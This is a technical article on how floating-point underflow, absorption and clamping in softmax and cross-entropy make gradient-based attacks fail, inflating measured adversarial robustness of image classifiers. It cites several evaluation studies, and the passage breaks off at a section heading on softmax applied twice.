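# Numerical stability of log-based losses in adversarial robustness evaluation

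## What a robustness evaluation computes, and in what arithmetic

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. To measure it, researchers take inputs that the classifier labels correctly, search for small changes that make it fail, and count the inputs for which the search finds none. The search usually follows the gradient of a loss function, and the common loss functions contain exponentials and logarithms, which computers evaluate with a limited number of digits. This limited precision can make the gradient vanish or point the wrong way. The search then fails for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

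### Logits, losses and robust accuracy

A classifier with K classes takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and returns K real numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but moves the largest probability closer to 1, because it multiplies the logit gap Δ, the distance between the largest and second-largest logits, by ten.

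Write y for the true class. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

−log p_y = LSE(z) − z_y

LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

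The attacker may change an input only within a perturbation budget ε. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. An adversarial example is an input within the budget that the model misclassifies.

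Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input, but failing to find one does not prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a high value alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

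The bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from a published 64.25% to zero. For another MNIST model the bound is tight, because a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32% and their attacks left 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most models come with no such proof, and how close the bound is to their true robust accuracy depends on the quality of the search.

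### One step of the attack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most popular search method. It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and can compute gradients through the model. Under the ℓ∞ rule each step has this form:

x_new = P( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function replaces each number with +1, 0 or −1, and every pixel then moves by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss. P is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack repeats this step tens or hundreds of times, often from a random starting point inside the budget.

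Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so an entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves its pixel exactly as far as an entry of 1,000. A tiny gradient therefore doesn't hinder an ℓ∞ attack as long as its signs are right. (An ℓ2 attack instead divides the gradient by its length. In exact arithmetic this also removes the magnitude, but computing the length requires squaring the entries, and the square of 10⁻³⁰ rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic unless the code rescales first.) An entry of exactly zero has a sign of zero, so its pixel does not move. If every entry is zero at the starting point, the input stays the same, the next gradient is zero too, and this repeats until the attack runs out of steps.

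This happens with ordinary models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a United States ballot. They ran 20 steps of PGD and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly 0.0. When they trained a ResNet-20, a common convolutional network, on their easier dataset, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 empty ones, but for none of them with a linear model.

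A wrongly signed gradient does more harm than a zero one, since it moves the input in the wrong direction. Croce and Hein write the gradient of cross-entropy as

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

and a small case shows how rounding can flip it. Take two classes and a pixel that, when brightened, raises the true-class logit at a rate of 3 and the other logit at a rate of 1. Let the wrong class have probability 10⁻¹². The exact gradient is −3 × 10⁻¹² + 1 × 10⁻¹² = −2 × 10⁻¹², so the attack should darken the pixel. But 1 − 10⁻¹² needs twelve digits, and a 32-bit number has about seven. The computer stores p_y as exactly 1, which in this format happens once the logit gap passes roughly 17. The first term becomes zero, the second survives, and the computed gradient is +10⁻¹². The attack brightens the pixel and makes the model more confident in the right answer.

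PGD also has weaknesses unrelated to rounding. Croce and Hein blame many of its failures on the fixed step size and on cross-entropy itself. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step and resumes from the best input so far.

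AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, combines four attacks. The first is APGD on cross-entropy, and the second is APGD on a targeted form of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which uses logits without exponentials. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model: 100 iterations per gradient-based run, nine target classes for the targeted attacks, and 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

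Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Six years later, RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, still relies on it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for testing a single budget and not indicating how far it falls short of the worst case. Across 13 held-out defences, their ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack on up to ten under the ℓ∞ norm and on twelve under ℓ2.

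### The number formats

A floating-point number is written in base-two scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent from a limited range. The exponent determines how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa determines how finely the format separates neighbouring numbers. Float32, the default in most deep-learning software, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. The usual measure of precision is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest value in the format.

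Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, give the limits of the four formats that matter here.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Smallest subnormal | Smallest normal | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 9.18 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
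| float32 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| float64 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.94 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 2.22 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Bfloat16 and float16 are both 16-bit formats. Bfloat16 has the same range as float32 but only two or three decimal digits of precision. Float16 is slightly more precise but has a very narrow range.

Overflow occurs when a result exceeds the largest number the format can represent, and the computer returns infinity. The exponential exp(x) overflows once x passes about 88.7 in float32 and bfloat16, 710 in float64, and 11.1 in float16. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) works through a softmax coded directly from its definition in float32. For the logits 10, 100 and 1,000, the last two exponentials overflow, so the sum is infinite, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Any arithmetic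 on a NaN yields another NaN, so this kind of failure remains visible in later results.

Underflow is the opposite of overflow. A result too small for the format becomes zero, and the program continues with an ordinary-looking number. If all the logits are very negative, for example −1,000 or below, every exponential in the naive softmax is zero and the quotient is 0/0, which is again NaN. Far more often, only some of the exponentials underflow, and the softmax returns exact zeros for a few classes and plausible values for the rest.

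Subnormal numbers extend the range from the smallest normal number down towards zero, but the smaller they are, the fewer digits they keep. Whether a computation uses them depends on the hardware and software. Blanchard and colleagues note that Intel's specification of bfloat16 leaves them out, in which case anything below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ becomes zero. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a documentation page for the deep-learning library PyTorch, the matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 processors replace subnormal float16 and bfloat16 values with zero but keep float32 ones. The page also notes that subnormal values occur more often in the backward pass, which computes gradients.

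The point at which exp(x) becomes zero depends on whether the arithmetic keeps subnormal numbers. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, put it at x ≈ −103.27 in float32 and −92.18 in bfloat16. These values are the logarithms of the smallest subnormal numbers, so without subnormals both cut-offs rise to about −87.3. They measured such underflows in three published language models (BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT), where a softmax determines how much weight each earlier word receives. This evidence comes from outside robustness testing, but the function is the same, and the zeros raised no error there either.

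Absorption occurs when one number is so much smaller than another that rounding their sum discards it. This can happen even when neither number is extreme. In float32, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1, so the computed logarithm is 0 instead of very nearly 10⁻⁸.

Mahmood and colleagues trace one of their zero gradients to this effect. For an image with logits 49.218 and −48.582, the exponentials are 2.37 × 10²¹ and 7.96 × 10⁻²². Their sum rounds to the first, so the probability of the true class is exactly 1. They report that the other probability underflows to zero, but this happens only on machines with subnormals switched off. The quotient is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, some 240 times the smallest subnormal number in float32. With subnormals switched on, this image produces the half-surviving gradient of the two-class case above, at least until further multiplications during backpropagation to the input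 reduce it to zero.

Cancellation is the loss of accuracy from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The subtraction itself may be exact, but it makes earlier rounding errors larger relative to the result. Suppose the true-class probability is 1 − 10⁻⁷. The nearest float32 number is about 1 − 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, a relative error of two parts in a hundred million. The gradient of cross-entropy requires subtracting this number from 1, and the result is 19% too large.

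Kloberdanz and colleagues studied 252 code changes concerning numerical stability in PyTorch and TensorFlow and attributed 47% to overflow, 34% to loss of precision and 16% to underflow. These figures probably understate underflow, because they cover only problems that somebody noticed, and a value that underflows to zero is harder to notice than an infinity or a NaN.

On Nvidia graphics processors since the Ampere generation, PyTorch can run float32 matrix multiplications and convolutions in TensorFloat-32 (TF32), which uses only the first ten bits of each input's mantissa. TF32 therefore has the range of float32 but roughly the precision of float16. By default, PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. According to PyTorch's note on Nvidia hardware, versions 1.7 to 1.11 also used it by default for matrix multiplications, so an older evaluation may have used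 TF32 almost throughout.

Mahmood and colleagues argue that TF32 makes zero gradients more frequent. If so, the effect must come through the network's layers, because TF32 applies only to convolutions and matrix multiplications, not to softmax or the logarithm. TF32 can therefore change the logits that enter a loss and the gradients that propagate back from it, but not the points at which exp overflows or underflows.

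Results also depend on the order of additions, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c). PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across devices, software versions or batch sizes. The differences are harmless for most inputs, but when an input's gradient is close to underflowing, they can determine whether the attack changes the input at all.

### Three causes of gradient masking

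Gradient masking is any condition in which gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Mahmood and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an incorrect estimate of the gradient during a white-box attack, but that excludes cases where the gradient is computed exactly and still doesn't lead the attack to an adversarial example. Three different causes all inflate robust accuracy, but they need different fixes.

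In cases of failed arithmetic, the exact gradient would guide the attack well but the computed one does not. The ballot classifiers come close to isolating this failure because they have only two classes. Their cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin loss, the wrong logit minus the true one. Cross-entropy increases with m, so the gradients of the two losses have the same sign at every pixel. Under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD uses only these signs and comparisons of loss values, so in exact arithmetic it would take identical steps on either loss from the same starting point.

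On a ResNet-20 trained with harder, ambiguous marks, APGD with a budget of 8/255 left a robust accuracy of 30.4% when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the margin loss. Only rounding could plausibly explain a gap that large. These models had no defence, and to the authors' knowledge gradient masking had previously been reported only in models with defences.

With three or more classes, the equivalence no longer holds, and the objective can guide the search badly even in exact arithmetic. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.40 to the true class and 0.30 to each of two others at one point. It classifies this point correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At a second point, it assigns 0.49 to the true class and 0.51 and 0 to the others. It misclassifies this point, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore ranks the first point higher, although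 only the second is a successful attack.

Other losses can also misguide a search. When Croce and Hein ran APGD on the plain DLR loss with five random restarts, one CIFAR-10 model still classified 48.41% of inputs correctly. The targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, lowered that to 35.93%. Neither form contains an exponential or a logarithm, so softmax underflow cannot explain the difference.

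The third cause is masking in the layers between the input and the logits. A component may be non-differentiable, or so jagged that its local slope poorly predicts its output a short distance away. In Croce and Hein's tests of a CIFAR-10 defence published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, even though it takes gradients of the logits directly and so bypasses softmax and the logarithm. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%. Models with random components cause a related difficulty because each gradient describes a slightly different model. For these models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradient computations at every step.

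Several of these causes can affect one model at once, and a lower robust accuracy under a new loss does not by itself show which is responsible. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss removes the exponentials but, with more than two classes, also changes the search direction. Running the same loss in float64 is a more informative comparison because it changes only the arithmetic, although even float64 is insufficient if the logits are large enough.

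## How logarithms, softmax and maxima lose their gradients

Software computes an attack's gradient by backpropagation. The forward pass computes the loss from the input, and the backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies by each operation's derivative in turn until it reaches the pixels. The exponentials, logarithms and maxima of the loss come last in the forward pass and therefore first in the backward pass, so any error they introduce enters every later multiplication. If the gradient is all zeros after these operations, it is also zero at the pixels. Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients of their ballot classifiers to the final softmax layer.

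### Infinities, logarithms of zero and clamps

Suppose a programmer codes the cross-entropy loss literally, as log Σ exp(z_i) − z_y, and a classifier returns the logits (90, 0) in float32 for an image of the first class. The exact loss is about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. But exp(90) is about 1.2 × 10³⁹, which is too large for float32, so the sum and the loss both become infinite. The backward pass divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. Each pixel then becomes NaN or, if the software defines the sign of NaN as zero, stays unchanged. If the pixels stay unchanged, the attack finishes without an error and the image counts as robust. In float16, a logit of 12 is enough to cause the same overflow.

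Standard libraries prevent the overflow by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*). The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1. The examples below all assume this subtraction.

Subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating does not protect a program that first computes probabilities and then takes their logarithm. Consider a targeted attack, which tries to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class t by minimizing −log p_t. If the logits are (110, 0) and t is the second class, p_t is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which float32 rounds to zero, so the loss is infinite. The backward pass multiplies the derivative of the logarithm, 1/p_t, by the derivative of the softmax, p_t(1 − p_t). The computer evaluates this as infinity times zero, which is NaN. In exact arithmetic, p_t cancels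 and the gradient with respect to z_t is −(1 − p_t), which here is very close to −1, its maximum strength.

Even a class that plays no part in the loss can cause a NaN. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a naively coded softmax and printed its ten probabilities for one image. The correct class had probability 1 and another class had exactly 0. Their backward pass divided the label vector by the probability vector, which gave 0/0 for that other class because its label was also 0. After a couple of passes through the training data, the weights, biases and loss were all NaN. This happened even in double precision, since one of the probabilities was about 10⁻³²¹, which only float64 can represent.

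Infinite logits cause a similar problem. Some models set a logit to −∞ to exclude a class, and subtracting very large logits can overflow to −∞. The log-sum-exp of a list containing only −∞ is correctly computed as −∞, but automatic differentiation returns NaN for its gradient. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) reports this failure in the first published code of Barron and colleagues, who have since corrected it.

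*SOAR* (2020), which proposes a regularizer for training robust models, describes the loss surface of very confident classifiers as having only two values, zero where the prediction is correct and infinite where it is wrong, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Some models trained with this regularizer gave their top class an average probability of 99.99%, and black-box attacks, which do not need the model's gradients, succeeded against them. However, the two-valued description does not fit a probability of 99.99%. With two classes, this corresponds to a logit gap of about 9.2 and a loss of 10⁻⁴, which float32 handles easily. The average does not show how many images had a computed probability of exactly 1.

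A common way to remove the infinity at log(0) is to put a floor under the probability, log(max(p, c)), or to add a small constant, log(p + c). With the floor, the loss is constant wherever p is below c, so the gradient is zero in the region where a targeted attack starts. The added constant changes the derivative with respect to the target logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p)/(p + c). For p = 10⁻¹² and c = 10⁻⁸, the derivative is about 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.

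If the loss has a single logarithm, the constant shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor and leaves the signs unchanged. If the loss adds up several logarithms, the constant shrinks each term's gradient by a different factor, so the direction of the total gradient changes too. In float16, a constant of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and has no effect.

Some code also clamps probabilities from above, for instance to the range from 10⁻⁷ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. This harms untargeted attacks because once p_y passes the upper limit, the loss is constant and every gradient entry is zero. For two classes in float32, this happens at a logit gap of about 16. Without the clamp, some gradient entries would stay nonzero up to a gap more than five times as large.

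### The cross-entropy gradient and its two thresholds

The cross-entropy loss is LSE(z) − z_y. Differentiating the log-sum-exp with respect to z_i gives exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax probability p_i. Differentiating z_y gives 1 for i = y and 0 for every other class. Therefore

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 for i = y, and p_i for i ≠ y

The gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Its entries sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The true-class entry is thus minus the sum of all the others, and the gradient with respect to the input becomes

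∇L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient raises each wrong logit relative to the true one, in proportion to its class's probability. A change that raises all the logits equally cancels out because it doesn't change the prediction.

This balance breaks in floating-point arithmetic well before the gradient disappears. One example is the pair of logits (20, 0) in float32, where the first class is the true one.

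| Step | Exact value | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials after subtracting 20 | 1 and 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 and 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Their sum | 1 + 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Loss | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Probabilities | 1 − 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 and 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gradient | −2.06 × 10⁻⁹ and +2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 and +2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |

The gap between 1 and the next larger float32 number is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, and adding less than half that gap to 1 has no effect, so the true-class entry is exactly zero. The runner-up's entry keeps its full accuracy because float32 represents tiny numbers with the same relative precision as larger ones.

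The attack now follows ∇z_2 instead of ∇(z_2 − z_1). As in the earlier two-class example, a pixel gets the wrong sign if it moves both logits in the same direction but moves the true one faster. The number of such pixels depends on the model. If z_2 always equals −z_1, then ∇z_2 is exactly half of ∇(z_2 − z_1), so every sign is right and an ℓ∞ attack is unaffected. If the logits tend to rise and fall together, the attack can keep raising both without getting closer to a misclassification.

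Training can increase this shared movement. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied networks trained for a long time without regularization. As long as the gradient entries sum to zero, training leaves the average of the final layer's weight vectors unchanged. Once the gradients of most training examples have lost their true-class entry, that average drifts and eventually grows exponentially, which adds a large common term to all the logits. This term would cancel in an intact gradient but not in one missing its true-class entry. Liu and colleagues did not run attacks, so the effect on robustness tests is inferred from their mathematics.

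Maaz derives the gap at which the true-class entry disappears. In a format with b significant bits, 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to 1 once exp(−Δ) falls below 2⁻ᵇ, which means

Δ > b ln 2

For float32, b is 24 and this absorption threshold is 16.64. Maaz also ran a program that generates random logits and checks whether the derivatives of softmax sum to zero. In PyTorch's float64 softmax, the program found a failure at the logits (0, 37), just above the predicted threshold of 36.74.

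Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues had earlier named this failure "Softmax Collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). Like Liu and colleagues, they use 2⁻²³ as the limit for float32, which gives a threshold of 15.94. That would be correct if computers cut off surplus digits, but they normally round to the nearest representable number. At gaps between 15.94 and 16.64, the sum rounds up, so the true-class entry remains nonzero but can be up to twice its correct value.

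The runner-up's entry stays nonzero until exp(−Δ) underflows. From this underflow threshold on, every entry is zero and the attack has no direction. The table gives both thresholds for two classes, assuming the loss is computed in the format shown.

| Format | Significant bits | True-class entry zero above | All entries zero above (subnormals set to zero) | All entries zero above (subnormals kept) |
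|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 7.62 | 9.70 | 16.64 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.55 | 87.34 | 92.19 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.64 | 87.34 | 103.28 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.74 | 708.40 | 744.44 |

With rounding to the nearest value, a result stays nonzero for another 0.69 beyond the limit in the last column. In bfloat16, the true-class entry of the gradient becomes zero at a probability of about 99.6%, which is an ordinary level of confidence. The entries for the other classes then stay nonzero over a very long range. In float16, the other entries also become zero soon after the true-class entry does, especially on hardware that discards subnormals.

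With more than two classes, the absorption threshold applies to m, the true logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the wrong ones, which is the log-odds loss with its sign reversed. If a 1,000-class classifier has 999 equal wrong logits, their exponentials add up, and the true-class entry stays nonzero until Δ reaches about 23.5. This requires the program to add the small exponentials together before it adds the 1. If it starts from 1 and adds them one at a time, each is lost to rounding and the threshold is 16.64 again.

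The thresholds also show up in training. Barron and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition with bfloat16 logits. With the standard loss, m ended at 5.1, just below the absorption threshold, and with a corrected loss it rose to 17.9. They concede that such extreme values are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives critical gaps of 16.64, 103.28 and 744.44 for half, single and double precision. These are the underflow thresholds when subnormals are kept. The half-precision threshold equals the absorption threshold of float32 only by coincidence. Both are 24 ln 2, because the smallest positive float16 number is 2⁻²⁴ and float32 has 24 significant bits.

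Absorption does not appear in Yu and Xu's analysis because they differentiate the logits after subtracting the maximum. When the true class has the largest logit, its shifted value is always zero and has no gradient, so any error in p_y − 1 is multiplied by zero. The remaining terms, p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), are correct. Code that backpropagates through the subtraction behaves this way, but the standard library functions that Barron and colleagues describe compute p_y − 1 directly and return zero for the true-class entry at the absorption threshold. For float32, the range between 16.64 and 103.28 is therefore less safe than Yu and Xu's single threshold suggests.

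APGD also uses the loss value to set its step size. Above the absorption threshold, the computed loss is zero everywhere, so no step raises it. APGD then keeps halving its step and returning to its first point, while plain PGD continues to follow whatever gradient remains. APGD may therefore be the weaker attack in this range.

### Small gradients and destroyed gradients

In the example with logits (20, 0), both exact gradient entries have a magnitude of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. They are small because the model is confident, and computing in float64 would not make them larger. However, the true-class entry becomes zero because of rounding error, and float64 would restore it.

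A sign-based attack ignores the size of the gradient, but small gradients can weaken other attacks. Some update the input with Adam, which divides the gradient by its recent magnitude plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient g, Barron and colleagues give the step as a fraction |g|/(|g| + 10⁻⁸) of its full size. If g is 2 × 10⁻⁹, the step is about 17% of its intended size in any number format, and only changing the constant or rescaling the loss would help.

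Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that near-zero losses hinder attacks even on undefended models. They trained eight image classifiers without explicit regularization and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Many of the images on which the attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. If the library adds the exponentials before taking the logarithm, these images would be beyond the absorption threshold and their float32 loss would be exactly zero, because the smallest positive result is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.

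Lee and Chandrakasan attacked the surviving images again, aiming the loss at the second most likely class. For a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, accuracy fell from 28.66% to 9.93% under a single full-size gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) and from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD. For a wide residual network on TinyImageNet, accuracy under FGSM fell from 19.78% to 3.36%. They gave the original PGD attack as many random starts as the compensated one, so extra attempts do not explain the compensated attack's improvement.

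Targeting another class could in principle change the search direction as well as the arithmetic, but the exact direction barely changes when the model starts out very confident and the runner-up j is well ahead of the other wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient is then approximately p_j ∇(z_j − z_y), and the targeted gradient is approximately ∇(z_j − z_y), without the tiny factor p_j. Rounding is therefore a good explanation for much of the FGSM improvement, although less so for images where several wrong classes are close together. Weight decay, which keeps weights and hence logits small, also reduced the effect. On another small CIFAR-10 network, the compensation lowered FGSM accuracy by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay and by 4.48 points with it.

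Yu and Xu measured the logit gaps of three published CIFAR-10 defences. The gaps were below 1 for hypersphere embedding, at most 10 for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, and about 5,000 to 25,000 for neural level sets. A 100-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of the neural level sets model from 81.30% to 79.12% with cross-entropy and to 40.07% with the margin loss. Cross-entropy failed here because of underflow. Float64 would not prevent this, since the gaps are far above 744, roughly where its exponentials underflow to zero.

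The hypersphere model also looked more robust under cross-entropy (61.43% robust accuracy) than under the margin loss (55.35%). Gaps below 1 rule out absorption and underflow. Yu and Xu attribute such cases to ordinary rounding errors, but one of their experiments is evidence against this. They rescaled the logits of the TRADES model so that the gap had a fixed value T at every step, and ran the attack in float16, float32 and float64. Robust accuracy varied similarly with T in all three formats, though underflow stopped the attack at different values of T. Without rescaling, the three formats gave nearly the same robust accuracy.

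Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in float64 than in float32, so if they had caused the variation with T, it should have disappeared in float64. Changing T also changes the objective, which explains the variation better. A large T gives nearly all the weight p_i to the runner-up, while a small T spreads it over all the wrong classes, so the attack moves in a different direction even in exact arithmetic.

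Rounding can also produce a nonzero gradient where the exact gradient is zero. Some losses compare the model's output q on a changed input with its output p on the original. Their gradient with respect to the new logits is q − p, which is zero at the starting point. Libraries may compute q and p by slightly different sequences of operations, and the difference is then rounding noise. In Maaz's test, two identical pairs of logits gave a gradient entry of −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ in float64. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves pixels by a full step even when the gradient is this small.

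Close to the starting point, the noise can be larger than the real gradient. When Barron and colleagues changed the logits (2, 1, 0) by −10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷ and 0 in float32, the standard loss gave a gradient whose second entry was nearly three times too small and whose third entry had the wrong sign.

### Averaging the loss over a batch

Evaluations usually attack images in batches, and most libraries average the loss over the batch by default, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size N. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change a sign-based step. In floating point, however, the runner-up's entry is now exp(−Δ)/N, which underflows at a gap smaller by ln N. For N = 128, ln N is 4.85, so the float32 underflow threshold falls from 103.28 to 98.43, or from 87.34 to 82.49 without subnormals. The absorption threshold stays at 16.64 because 1 and exp(−Δ) are added before the division.

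Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how batch size affects attacks. They used the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, an extra test set for the 1,000-class ImageNet task, and four pre-trained classifiers (InceptionV3, Xception, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They ran a single-step attack and a 32-step PGD attack under both norms, with batch sizes doubling from 1 to 128. They repeated every run five times and averaged the results.

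Larger batches weakened every attack on every model, and the effect was stronger under the ℓ2 norm. The success rate fell most for ℓ2 PGD on InceptionV3, from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. When Redgrave and Crum summed the loss over the batch instead of averaging it, the decline disappeared. The attacks were weaker in 16-bit arithmetic at every batch size, but for large batches a summed loss in 16 bits often worked better than an averaged loss in 32 bits.

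The comparison of sum and mean is convincing evidence that averaging caused the decline. Redgrave and Crum attribute the decline to vanishing gradients, but this is less certain because they did not count zero gradients or report logit gaps. All their batch sizes are powers of two, and dividing a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the division causes no rounding error unless the result is close to underflow. For underflow at the logits to explain a drop of nine percentage points, about one image in eleven would need a logit gap within a narrow band near the threshold.

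The ℓ2 attack also squares the gradient entries, so underflow begins at roughly half the usual gap, which is consistent with the stronger decline under that norm. Attack code often adds a small constant to the gradient's length to avoid division by zero. With such a constant, averaging over 128 images would shorten the steps even for gradients far from underflow. However, Redgrave and Crum's formula does not include one, and the constant would not explain the decline under the ℓ∞ norm, where only the signs of the gradient entries matter.

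### Maxima

The maximum of several logits has a gradient of 1 for the largest and 0 for the others. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true one, so its gradient is +1 for the largest wrong logit and −1 for the true one. These values stay the same however confident the model is, whether the two logits differ by 20 or 20,000.

A drawback of the margin loss is that it ignores every class except the true one and the wrong one with the highest logit. Suppose the true logit is 8 and the wrong logits are 5.00 and 4.99. Cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes almost equal weight, but the margin loss uses only the first. The attack raises that logit, which keeps it above the other, so the attack tends to keep targeting the same class even if the other would have been easier to reach. Where the two wrong logits tie, the gradient jumps from one class to the other. The derivative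 does not exist at the exact tie, and the software either picks one class or splits the gradient between them. This weakness comes from the objective and would remain in exact arithmetic.

Some programs take the maximum over probabilities instead of logits, which brings the rounding problems back because backpropagation then passes through the softmax. The derivative of p_i is p_i(1 − p_i) with respect to its own logit and −p_i p_j with respect to the logit of another class j. For the logits (20, 0), the exact gradient of p_2 − p_1 is about (−4.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.1 × 10⁻⁹). Float32 returns (0, 4.1 × 10⁻⁹), losing the first component as it does with cross-entropy.

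With the logits (200, 10, 60), the computed probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the maximum over the wrong classes is a tie between two zeros. Software that breaks ties by position selects the second class, although the third has a logit larger by 50. The gradient is zero for all three logits whichever class is selected. Taking the maximum over logits instead would have selected the third class and given gradients of +1 and −1.

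Maxima also occur inside networks. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a layer, and the common activation function ReLU returns the larger of its input and zero. The gradient at the current input passes only through the units active there, but a step can activate others. Lee and Chandrakasan found that one FGSM step with a budget of 8/255 switched about 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the pooling units in a small CIFAR-10 network.

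For the backward pass, they replaced both operations with smooth approximations. This usually lowered the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, but on a wide residual network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. Under PGD, it fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so fewer units switch between updates. Greater numerical precision would not help, because the computed gradient is correct at the point where the attack evaluates it.

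### Softmax applied twice

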